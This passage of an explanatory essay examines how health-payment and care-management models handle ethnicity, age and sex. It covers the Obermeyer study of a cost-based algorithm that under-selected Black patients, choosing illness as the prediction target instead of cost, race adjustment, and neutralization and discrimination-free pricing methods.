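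Medicare has tried something similar with accountable care organizations. *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities* (Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adjusted payments to these organizations using social data about patients and their neighborhoods, and paid more to those caring for disadvantaged people. The adjustment doesn't depend on how much these patients spent in the past, so it can raise payments even where a cost model would lower them.

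Better data on health could also move money toward underserved groups. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025), in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, tested a formula that combined patients' answers about their health with a shorter list of diagnoses. It shifted payments in a way that supports equity and gave plans less reason to exaggerate diagnoses. Under such a formula, a plan can receive more money for a person who reports poor health even if no doctor has recorded the cause. The method does have to account for people who don't answer the survey.

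Massachusetts Medicaid uses social data in its payment models. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* argues that payments should cover the cost of meeting each person's needs instead of copying past spending that may have been unfair. The state introduced capitation for primary care in 2023, and *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* compared payments across racial groups to confirm that the model paid slightly more for minority patients. This check requires data on race, but the model does not use race to set payments.

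## What if spending is a poor measure of need?

A cost model can predict every group's spending accurately and still direct extra care to the wrong patients, because people who have trouble getting care cost less than others who are equally ill. Leaving ethnicity out doesn't prevent this if the model uses past spending. Predicting illness instead of cost helps much more, although illness records also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

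### A care program that ranked patients by cost

The best-known case is a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the tool at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, target and scores, which is unusual for research on a commercial product. Health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

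The tool used a year of claims data to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their doctors to consider enrollment.

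Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. They measured health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. They also used blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anemia, which show how severe a disease is and whether treatment is controlling it.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

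The researchers simulated swaps to estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this. They replaced a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient was sicker, and stopped when the two were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation and isn't a forecast of what a better model would do. The simulation replaced healthier White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients who had also missed the cutoff. It also used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%.

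### Right about costs, wrong about illness

The tool did what its developers designed it to do. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the next year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found no bias against Black patients.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Their average spending was still higher than White patients' ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were considerably sicker, so a group's spending can be above average and still be too low for its needs.

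*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance are central to racial spending gaps in the United States. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap at this hospital, because every patient was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap arises from many of the same barriers as in Medicare, including lack of transport and distrust. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors were more likely to accept recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

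### Why the omission helps in Medicare but not here

Medicare's formula also leaves out ethnicity, yet it overestimates Black beneficiaries' spending, which raises payments to their plans. The results probably differ mainly because the care management tool used past spending and Medicare's formula doesn't.

Medicare's formula predicts the same cost for two people of the same age and sex with the same diagnoses, even if one of them rarely gets treatment. The care management tool also used each patient's past costs, procedures and drugs. If a Black patient with heart failure had received less treatment than a White patient with heart failure, the tool's data included that difference, and it predicted that her future costs would be lower too.

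The invented groups A and B show the effect in its purest form. Members of B spend $1,000 less than equally healthy members of A, and nobody's spending changes from year to year. Last year's spending is therefore a perfect predictor, and it also reveals which group an ill person belongs to:

| | Last year's spending | Prediction from last year's spending | Prediction from diagnosis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
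| Ill member of A | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,400 |
| Ill member of B | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,400 |

If a program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $4,500 and uses the model based on past spending, it admits every ill member of A and nobody from B. Adding a marker for group membership to that model would not change its predictions. If the model used only diagnosis, no cutoff could separate the ill members of A from those of B.

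Basing payments on past spending would also remove the accidental help that group B gets from a formula based on diagnosis. The payment for the average member of B would fall from $3,280 to $2,800. Keeping past spending out of Medicare's formula therefore protects the higher payments for Black beneficiaries, as well as removing a reason for plans to overspend.

Real spending varies from year to year, so past bills are less informative than in the example. The tool's predictions still accounted for essentially all of the spending gap between Black and White patients, since spending was no lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same score.

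### When more information makes predictions worse

The proof that extra information can't hurt a patient assumes that the model predicts the outcome that matters to her. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when an extra variable does harm because the model predicts a stand-in, such as spending, instead of need. Adding the variable generally makes the model worse at predicting need if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is related to spending but not to need, or is related to the two in opposite directions.

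In the invented population, past spending meets this condition. Define each person's need as what they would spend with A's access to care, which is $5,000 for anyone who is ill and $2,000 for anyone who is healthy. Among people in the same health, last year's spending depends on their group but has nothing to do with their need. A model that uses it is exactly right about A's needs and $1,000 too low for everyone in B. A model that uses only diagnosis is $600 too low for ill people and $400 too low for healthy people. The average squared errors are:

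with past spending: ½ × 0² + ½ × 1,000² = 500,000

with diagnosis alone: ½ × 600² + ½ × 400² = 260,000

So the model that predicts spending perfectly has nearly twice the squared error when judged on need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested this on an artificial version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 variables and one with the 128 that remained after removing past spending, age, sex and race. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

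This supports leaving out past spending when a model has to be trained on cost, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from past spending and how much from the demographic variables. Leaving out past spending isn't always right, because high bills can indicate that a patient's heart failure is severe, which a diagnosis code may not show. To find out whether leaving it out does more harm than good, an analyst needs a direct measure of need for at least a sample of patients. If that measure is available for every patient, the analyst can train the model to predict need instead of cost.

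### Choosing a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, all without race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest predictions, and what share of those patients were Black.

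| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model became worse at finding the most expensive patients, but that matters less because care management can't prevent most spending. It works mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. The model trained on illness found almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). Even a health system that only wanted to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, and this would also select more Black patients.

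Doctors did little to correct the tool's results. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, not significantly different from the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Enrolling the patients predicted to be sickest within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million privately insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer kept the same inputs and still left out race.

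Recent work on the artificial data supports changing the target. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial scores into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, almost exactly the observed average of 1.36. But the scores underpredicted by 0.78 conditions for the third of the sample with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and overpredicted for healthier patients.

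The scores disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. The underpredicted group included 49% of Black patients and 33% of White patients. Within that group, the scores underpredicted Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or illness. The overall gap between Black and White patients was 0.13 conditions with the illness model, 0.47 smaller than with the cost model.

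The choice of target also affected men and women differently. The model trained on cost overpredicted women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on illness had no detectable gap. Women in these data evidently cost more than men with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that ranks patients by cost could favor women over equally ill men. The gap was only 0.11 for the commercial score, so its size varies between cost models.

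An analyst may not need much data to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased target using only 1,024 records, 3% of the hospital's released data.

### Illness records depend on access too

A count of chronic conditions misses illnesses that have not been diagnosed. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, with 40 ill people in A and 60 in B. Doctors have diagnosed all 40 in A but only 40 of the 60 in B, because the other 20 never reach a clinic. A program that selects patients by recorded illness would then give half its places to B, which is far better than none but less than B's 60% share of the ill.

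Researchers who compare the model's predictions with recorded illness wouldn't notice the error, because the 20 undiagnosed people look healthy in the data. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their audit. Their scores overpredicted most for patients who had high past costs but no routine laboratory tests (0.92 conditions predicted, 0.20 observed). Some of those patients may have had few illnesses on record because nobody had tested them.

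Missing records are also more common for some groups than others. Chen and colleagues report that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider with electronic health records. They also cite a study in which facts about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than patients' physical measurements did. A model meant to learn about illness from medical records can therefore learn a good deal about how doctors treat patients instead.

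Other targets have different problems. A simple count of chronic conditions treats mild high blood pressure and heart failure as equal. Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026), in *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, propose choosing patients by a weighted sum of 38 conditions, which solves that problem but not missing diagnoses. Predicting the benefit of treatment may have an advantage, since the sickest patients aren't always those a program can help most. But Coots and colleagues describe concerns about a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life screening would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, partly because of lower incomes, so the model may give them lower priority for screening.

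Hospital visits depend less on a doctor's earlier diagnosis, but predictions of them can still be inaccurate for some groups. At the University of California, Davis, a care management model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next year. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 114,311 patients. Compared with White patients, the model underestimated the risk of hospitalization for African American, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial patients. It also underestimated the risk for people in disadvantaged neighborhoods.

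The target probably didn't cause these errors, because the patients did go to the hospital more often than the model predicted. Poor inputs are a more likely cause. Health equity experts had warned the team that data may be missing for patients who face barriers to care, such as a lack of transport.

### Using race to correct for poor records

If the inputs are less reliable for one group but the target is sound, adding ethnicity can help that group. For example, the lack of a diagnosis is weaker evidence of health in people who rarely see a doctor. Suppose the program could test everyone in A and B for the illness and train a model on the results, but then had to use ordinary medical records to choose patients. Among the 120 people with no diagnosis, 20 are ill, all of them in B. Without a group marker, the model would give each of the 120 a risk of one in six. With the marker, it would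 give undiagnosed members of B a risk of one in three and undiagnosed members of A a risk of zero.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, looked for this effect in predictions of who would develop bowel cancer within ten years. They used data on 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults, mostly recruited from community health centers in the American South. Doctors ask about family history of bowel cancer because it raises the risk. Black participants were less likely to report one (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often.

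In a model without race, a reported family history multiplied the estimated odds of bowel cancer by 1.26. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history differ by race, the figure was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02, or almost no increase, for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

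The model without race underpredicted cancer risk for Black participants, and adding race largely corrected this. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk when the model left out race, and 74.4% when it included race. But adding race barely improved the model's ability to rank patients, as the probability that it ranked a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not only rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

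The study is better evidence that race improved the predictions than that it did so by making up for poor records. If unreported family history were the only reason for the 1.38, and it raised risk as much as it does for White participants, then a share h of the Black participants who reported none would have to have one, where:

1 + 0.80h = 1.38

This gives an h of about 47%, which is implausible when only 8.4% of White participants reported a family history. Most of the difference must have other causes. Zink and colleagues suggest unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors. Their results still held when they added income, education and insurance to the model.

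Claims data can have the same weakness as family histories, but Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help if the target is biased. Their own target was cancer, which they measured using registries and death records as well as surveys. A care management program that added race to a model of illness might find more Black patients whose diagnoses are missing. But adding race to a model of spending would probably lower Black patients' scores, because they cost less than White patients with the same illnesses.

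## Should age and sex be treated differently from ethnicity?

There is a stronger case for including age in a payment formula than for including ethnicity. Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, and older people's care costs more largely because they are sicker or closer to death. The case for including sex is weaker than its long use suggests. Cost differences between the sexes don't even out over a lifetime, and for most older people in Medicare, including sex corrects a smaller error than those CMS already accepts for several ethnic groups. Premiums are different because people with higher predicted costs pay more themselves.

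### Tests that ethnicity would also pass

Technical standards don't explain why formulas use age and sex but not ethnicity. CMS (2024) cites an actuarial standard for sorting people into risk classes. Under that standard, a characteristic should be related to expected costs, and each class should be large enough for reliable estimates. Age and sex meet both conditions. Ethnicity would too, because Medicare's formula overpredicts Black beneficiaries' spending and there are enough of them for a reliable estimate.

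Resistance to manipulation is also not a reason to treat age and sex differently from ethnicity. A plan can record more diagnoses, but it can't change its members' age, sex or ethnicity.

Data quality is a somewhat better reason to treat ethnicity differently. Birth dates are rarely wrong, whereas the ethnicity codes that Reitsma and colleagues used depend partly on an algorithm that estimates ethnicity, and they describe misclassification as a persistent problem. But misclassification would make an ethnicity factor less accurate without making the correct factor zero.

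The most convincing reason to treat ethnicity differently is that adjusting for it could lower payments for groups that get less care. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that if people with social disadvantages get less care, a model may give those disadvantages negative coefficients. It thinks payment formulas should leave out such factors, because they would penalize plans that try to meet these patients' needs. It includes race and ethnicity among these factors. This objection depends on why a group spends less, so it could also apply to age and sex.

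### Twenty-four cells

Medicare's formula puts each person into one of 24 cells by age and sex, 12 for women and 12 for men, each with its own factor. This lets the gap between women and men differ by age, which separate coefficients for age and sex would not. The table shows some of the factors that CMS uses for people who live at home and are not on Medicaid.

| Age | Women | Men | Women minus men |
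|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0.238 | 0.106 | $1,373 |
| 45–54 | 0.340 | 0.215 | $1,300 |
| 60–64 | 0.436 | 0.345 | $947 |
| 65–69 | 0.330 | 0.332 | −$21 |
| 75–79 | 0.465 | 0.502 | −$385 |
| 85–89 | 0.624 | 0.664 | −$416 |
| 95 and over | 0.742 | 0.896 | −$1,602 |

The drop at 65 reflects a change of population, since younger people qualify for Medicare through disability.

According to CMS, the age and sex factors account for the cost of diseases that the formula leaves out, along with other differences in spending between age and sex groups. CMS gives the example of a 74-year-old man on Medicaid who has diabetes, heart failure and a recent heart attack. He also has a cough, a bruised hand and a sprained wrist, for which the formula adds no separate amount. His predicted cost is $19,703, of which $6,512 comes from his age and sex. Part of that $6,512 covers the average cost of ailments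 like his cough and sprained wrist among men in their early seventies.

An age factor can also fall as people get older. For women in nursing homes, it drops from 1.188 at ages 65 to 69 to 0.481 at 95 and over, or from about $12,400 to $5,000. The oldest residents are unlikely to be healthier than the younger ones, so something other than better health must explain the decline.

### Does age raise costs, or does approaching death?

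Average spending rises with age, but so does the share of people who are about to die, and the last months of life are expensive. Suppose that anyone who will die within the year costs $40,000 and anyone else costs $6,000, whatever their age. If 2% of 65-year-olds and 10% of 85-year-olds die within the year, the averages are:

at 65: 0.98 × $6,000 + 0.02 × $40,000 = $6,680

at 85: 0.90 × $6,000 + 0.10 × $40,000 = $9,400

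The average is 41% higher at 85, although age itself has no effect on anyone's spending in this example.

In *Ageing of population and health care expenditure*, Zweifel, Felder and Meiers (1999) argued that real spending works much like this. They studied about 1,000 members of two Swiss sickness funds who died between 1983 and 1992. Spending rose steeply over the last two years of life, but beyond 65 it didn't depend on age. They concluded that longer lives would add less to healthcare spending than most experts expected, because the expensive final months would come later. They called the link between an aging population and rising costs a possible "red herring".

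The finding about dying patients has held up better than the conclusion about aging. *The “red herring” after 20 years* (Breyer and Lorenz, 2020) points out that everyone in the Swiss sample was dying, so the data could not show how costs change with age among people who survive. Only 12% to 16% of health spending occurs in the last three years of life. If survivors' costs rise with age, longer lives can raise total spending even when the cost of dying stays the same.

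The Swiss researchers answered their critics in *Population Ageing and Health Care Expenditure* (Zweifel, Felder and Werblow, 2004), using data on survivors as well as people who had died. After age 50, spending still rose with age in both groups, but much less than in the population as a whole. Breyer and Lorenz object that the model represented age only by age and age squared, which forces the relationship between age and spending into a parabola. Real spending climbs ever faster from 40 to 70 and then falls at very high ages, a pattern no parabola can fit. They recommend five-year age brackets or a similarly flexible method. Medicare's cells use five-year brackets from 65 onward.

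Later research suggests that whether age or nearness to death matters more depends on the kind of care. In Britain, Seshamani and Gray found that hospital costs rose tenfold between the fifth year before death and the last, while the cost of the final year was only about 30% higher for people dying at 80 than at 65. Among 750,000 Italian adults, Atella and Conti found that spending on drugs, tests and specialist visits rose fivefold between the ages of 40 and 80, but was only 30% higher in the last year of life than in an average year. Age also matters more than nearness to death for long-term care. There is therefore more reason to use age in a formula for paying clinics for care outside hospitals than in one that covers only hospital stays.

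None of this gives a payer a reason to drop age from a formula. A payer knows how old its members are but not when they will die, and if it paid extra after each death, plans would earn more when their members died. Even if age were only a stand-in for approaching death, an age factor would still match the average payment for 85-year-olds to their average cost. The payer would overpay for those who survive the year and underpay for those who don't. A large plan can absorb the losses, but a plan that could tell which members were dying would have a reason to push them out.

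Diagnoses reduce the need to use age or life expectancy to predict spending. Shang and Goldman found that age adds little to predictions once a model includes life expectancy, and that life expectancy becomes less useful once the model includes measures of health. Breyer and Lorenz see little use for the second result in forecasting national spending, because governments rarely have forecasts of how common each disease will be. But a payment formula already includes every member's diagnoses, so its age factor only has to cover costs that the diagnoses don't predict.

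It is consistent to keep age in the formula as a stand-in while objecting to ethnicity, because the two stand in for different things. Age mostly stands in for illness and approaching death, which call for more care, while an ethnicity factor that lowers predicted costs would largely stand in for obstacles to getting care. Breyer and Lorenz argue that where everyone has access to care and patients pay little for it, differences in spending between people most likely reflect medical need. That is plausible for age but much less so for ethnicity, because Black Medicaid enrollees, who also pay little or nothing for care, filled fewer diabetes prescriptions than comparable White enrollees.

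It may not be entirely true of age either. Doctors consider a hip replacement more worthwhile if the patient has many years left to benefit, so they may do less for the very old. Among people close to death, average spending falls with age from about 50 onward. This could explain the falling factors in nursing homes, where many residents are near the end of their lives. If some of those residents would have wanted and benefited from more treatment, the formula reproduces their undertreatment just as an ethnicity factor would. It's impossible to tell from the data how many such residents there are.

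### What evens out over a lifetime

If clinics receive less for young adults than for older people, they will receive more for those same young adults when they are old. People do not move between ethnic groups as they age, so a formula that pays less for Black members pays less for the same people every year of their lives.

The argument matters most when people pay for their own insurance. Suppose care costs $2,000 a year in the younger half of adult life and $6,000 in the older half, and each half has the same number of people. Insurers could charge people what their age group costs, or charge everyone $4,000. Someone who lives through both halves pays an average of $4,000 a year either way.

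This balance depends on the rules staying the same. If a country switches from a flat premium to age-based premiums just as a person enters the older half, she pays $4,000 a year and then $6,000, an average of $5,000. Someone the same age in a country that makes the opposite switch pays $2,000 and then $4,000, an average of $3,000.

Premiums and costs also don't balance out for people who die early. Under a flat premium, they pay $4,000 a year for care that costs $2,000 and never reach the years when they would get the difference back. On average, men die younger than women, and Black Americans die younger than White Americans. A flat premium can therefore move money between the sexes and between ethnic groups over whole lifetimes.

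An aging population also upsets the balance between generations. Breyer and Lorenz expect that in the coming decades, the number of people over 65 per 100 people of working age will rise by 20 or more in many rich countries and by over 30 in southern Europe. If the older group in the example grew from half of adults to 60%, the flat premium would rise from $4,000 to $4,400. Today's young would then pay more over their lives than their grandparents did.

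These are reasons to expect only a rough balance. For ethnicity and sex there isn't even a rough balance, because few people ever change either.

### What the sex factor measures

Some of the difference in cost between women and men comes from pregnancy, childbirth and contraception. None of the 115 diagnosis categories in Medicare's formula covers pregnancy, so the factors for younger women include the cost of pregnancy. If those factors were too low, plans would have a reason to avoid women who might have children.

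But reproduction can't explain the whole gap. Among disabled people who are not on Medicaid, women's factors exceed men's by $1,373 under the age of 35 and by $947 at ages 60 to 64, well past the age when most women can become pregnant. Among disabled people with full Medicaid benefits, the gap disappears by the early sixties, but more than half of it remains at ages 45 to 54. The kinds of disability may differ by age and sex, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

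The rest of the gap may come from illnesses that the formula doesn't list, from women going to the doctor more readily, or from doctors treating women and men differently. The audit of care management scores described earlier found that women cost more than men with the same number of chronic conditions, which is consistent with all three explanations. Which explanation is right affects whether a lower factor for men is fair. If men cost less because they put off seeing a doctor, using it means accepting their neglected health as normal. The same objection applies to a negative factor for Black patients.

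An analyst could start by removing pregnancy and other reproductive care from the spending data and refitting the formula. The analyst would then need to compare any remaining difference between women and men with blood tests and other measures that depend less on who seeks care.

After 65, men have higher factors than women. A likely reason is that men die at a higher rate than women of the same age. With the invented costs above, dying within the year adds $34,000 to a person's spending, so a death rate just over one percentage point higher among men would be enough to produce the $385 gap at ages 75 to 79.

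Removing sex from the formula would do little harm at ages 75 to 79. About 55% of the beneficiaries Reitsma and colleagues studied were women, so if the other coefficients stayed the same, a shared factor would overpay by about $170 for each woman and underpay by about $215 for each man. The existing formula is wrong by more than that for Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American beneficiaries. Accuracy therefore can't justify using sex at these ages while leaving out ethnicity. The case for using sex is stronger among younger disabled people and those over 95, where the gaps exceed $1,000, and it would be stronger still in a formula for a working-age population with many births.

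### People the two markers don't fit

Medicare's cells allow only two values for sex, so a transgender person gets the factor for whichever sex is in the record. For a disabled 30-year-old who is not on Medicaid, the predicted cost would be $1,373 higher if the person were recorded as female rather than male. At 67 the difference would be $21.

Neither value of the sex marker measures what transgender people cost. They make up a small part of every cell, so the regression sets each factor almost entirely by other people's spending. It doesn't force the average error for transgender people to zero, so it could predict too much or too little for them. The marker also doesn't show which organs a person has, what hormones they take or which screening tests they need.

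The marker may matter far more for one rare disease. The formula has a category called "Hemophilia, Male", worth 30.706 for a disabled person who is not on Medicaid, or about $319,000 a year. The neighboring category for other clotting disorders is worth 0.640, or about $6,700. If CMS applies the first category only to people recorded as male, as its name suggests, a plan could lose most of its payment for a transgender woman with severe hemophilia when she corrects her marker, even though her treatment would cost the same. A category based on the type and severity of hemophilia would avoid the problem.

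Quality measures raise a similar issue, because a clinic can't tell from a sex marker alone whether a transgender patient needs a mammogram. In 2023, CMS reported that NCQA, which develops many of these measures, was reviewing those that define patients in gendered terms, such as breast cancer screening. Most commenters supported the change.

### Paying the plan or charging the customer

A high predicted cost helps older people when it is used in a payment formula but hurts them when it is used to set their premiums, and American law treats the two uses differently. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has barred insurers from charging the oldest adults more than three times what they charge the youngest for individual policies, and from charging women and men different prices.

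Suppose that younger customers cost $2,000 a year and older ones cost $8,000, with equal numbers of each. Without a limit, premiums could match these costs. With the three-to-one limit, premiums of $2,500 for the young and $7,500 for the old would just cover the total cost. Each younger customer would pay $500 more than she costs, and each older one $500 less. A flat premium of $5,000 would raise both differences to $3,000.

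The three-to-one limit can also affect who enrolls. If half the young customers leave because $2,500 is too much, the premiums needed to cover everyone else rise to about $2,570 for young customers and $7,710 for older ones. That could persuade more young people to leave, though subsidies and enrollment rules can slow this process.

The exchanges also need risk adjustment because insurers that attract many older customers would otherwise lose $500 on each of them. CMS (2025) explains that the transfers between insurers take age-based premiums into account, so that they reflect health risk and not other differences in cost. In the example, an insurer already collects $7,500 from an older customer, $2,500 more than the average premium, so the transfer only has to add $500. If it paid the full $3,000 by which her cost exceeds the average, the insurer would receive $10,500 for someone who costs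 $8,000.

A ban on using sex in premiums makes sex more useful for risk adjustment. If 30-year-old women cost $5,000 on average and 30-year-old men cost $4,000, an insurer that charges both $4,500 makes $500 per man and loses $500 per woman. It could then design its plans to appeal to men. A risk-adjustment transfer that accounts for sex removes that incentive without charging women more.

The European Union reached a similar rule on sex through the courts. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging women and men different prices, but let countries make exceptions where reliable statistics showed a difference in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged Belgium's use of the exception. In March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exception with no time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, and struck it down from 21 December 2012. From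 then on, insurers had to charge women and men the same price for the same cover under new policies.

The ruling didn't depend on the statistics being wrong. It also didn't affect age-based premiums, and European Commission guidance allowed insurers to keep considering customers' sex for internal purposes, such as deciding how much money to hold in reserve. Charging men and women the same price helps women where they cost insurers more, as with health insurance during the years when they might have children, but hurts them where they cost less, as young women do in car insurance.

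### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Disputes over premiums usually stem from two ideas of what insurance is for. One is actuarial fairness, under which people pay the expected cost of their own risk. Its supporters regard this as equal treatment, because people with equal risks pay equal prices and nobody has to subsidize other people's predictable bills. They add that if young people pay more than they cost, many will drop their insurance, and those who remain will have to pay more. In their view, a government that wants to help older or sicker people can do so openly through taxes.

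Supporters of solidarity think that the healthy should help pay for the sick, including those whose illness was predictable. People don't choose their age, their sex or most of their diseases, so a premium based on them charges people for bad luck. On this view, contributions should be equal or depend on income, and care should depend on need. For example, a premium based on expected costs charges only the mother for a pregnancy, even though the child has two parents.

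Better prediction makes the conflict worse. The American Academy of Actuaries, in a passage that CMS quotes, says that if everyone knew in advance when an illness would strike and what it would cost, there would be "no reason for insurance". Actuarially fair premiums would then equal each person's own medical bills. Supporters of such premiums can reply that nobody can predict that well, and Medicare's low R² supports this. But as models improve, premiums based on their predictions would spread less of the cost of illness.

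Actuarial fairness and solidarity can both justify paying health plans more for older and sicker members. Supporters of actuarial fairness want a plan to receive enough for the risks it takes on. Those who favor solidarity want every plan to welcome older and sicker people, which also requires higher payments for them. Both groups can support an age factor in Medicare's formula while disagreeing about what an 85-year-old should pay for her own insurance.

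Actuarial fairness and solidarity also lead to different payments when ethnicity is considered, because Black patients' spending is low relative to their need. An actuarially fair payment would match that lower spending, while a payment based on solidarity should cover the care those patients need.

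## Can a model learn from demographic data without paying by it?

An analyst can use ethnicity or sex to fit a cost model and still get a formula that makes the same prediction for two people who differ only in that attribute. In neutralization, the analyst fits the model with the attribute, then gives everyone the same value of it when making predictions. In fair regression, the analyst fits the model with a limit on how far its predictions may miss for named groups. Neutralization stops other variables from standing in for the attribute, but it moves little money between groups. Fair regression can move as much money as a payer wants, with almost no loss of accuracy in Medicare data, but someone has to choose the amount.

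### Fit with the marker, then hold it constant

Two Belgian economists, Schokkaert and Van de Voorde, developed neutralization for paying health plans. Their 2004 paper, *Risk Selection and the Specification of the Conventional Risk Adjustment Formula*, deals with factors that affect spending but that a payer doesn't want to pay for, such as an insurer's inefficiency. Suppose older people tend to belong to a wasteful insurer. A regression on age alone will then treat some of the waste as a cost of being old, and the formula will overpay for old age. The same omitted-variable bias makes the estimated effect of illness reflect group B's lower spending in the invented population.

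*Incentives for risk selection and omitted variables in the risk adjustment formula* (2006) proposes including a variable that shouldn't affect payments in the regression, to avoid biasing the other coefficients, and then removing its effect when calculating payments. Belgium has done this with the supply of medical care, which its regressions use to explain spending but which doesn't affect the payments.

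In the invented population, the regression with a group marker predicts $2,000, plus $3,000 for illness, minus $1,000 for members of B. Half the population is in B, so the natural value to give everyone is one half. The formula becomes:

payment = $2,000 − ½ × $1,000 + $3,000 (if ill) = $1,500 + $3,000 (if ill)

Illness regains its full weight of $3,000, after falling to $2,800 when the analyst simply left ethnicity out.

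| | Actual spending | Payment, ethnicity left out | Payment, ethnicity neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy member of A | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,500 |
| Ill member of A | $5,000 | $4,400 | $4,500 |
| Healthy member of B | $1,000 | $1,600 | $1,500 |
| Ill member of B | $4,000 | $4,400 | $4,500 |

When the analyst leaves ethnicity out, a plan does $200 worse on an ill member than on a healthy one from the same group. In A, it loses $600 on an ill member and $400 on a healthy one. In B, it makes $400 on an ill member and $600 on a healthy one. Neutralization removes this reason to avoid ill people, because the plan then loses $500 on every member of A and makes $500 on every member of B.

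That remaining difference between the groups is harmless in the Belgian economists' main example, because a wasteful insurer should pay for its own waste. It is more of a problem with ethnicity, because a plan can try to recruit members of B and discourage members of A. Neutralization slightly increases the reward for doing so, from $960 to $1,000 a person, and lowers R² from 89.1% to 88.6%. The average payment for a member of B rises only from $3,280 to $3,300, so neutralization does little for a payer that wants to send more money to underserved patients.

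The payer could instead treat everyone as a member of A. The formula would then pay $2,000 plus $3,000 for illness, which is what each person would spend with A's access to care. The average payment for B would be $3,800, but the average for the whole population would rise from $3,000 to $3,500. If the budget is fixed, the payer has to recover the extra $500 per person. Subtracting $500 from every payment gives the formula above again. Cutting every payment by a seventh would save the same amount, but illness would then add only $2,571 to a payment, less than it did before any correction.

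### The same idea as an insurance price

Actuaries have reached the same method from the other direction, by asking how an insurer can set premiums without using a forbidden attribute even indirectly. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, compare three prices. Write x for the permitted facts about a customer, such as smoking, and d for the protected attribute. The best-estimate price uses both:

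μ(x, d) = expected cost of a customer with x and d

The unawareness price uses only x. It is still an average of best-estimate prices over the groups, and its weights are each group's share of customers with the same x:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d given x)

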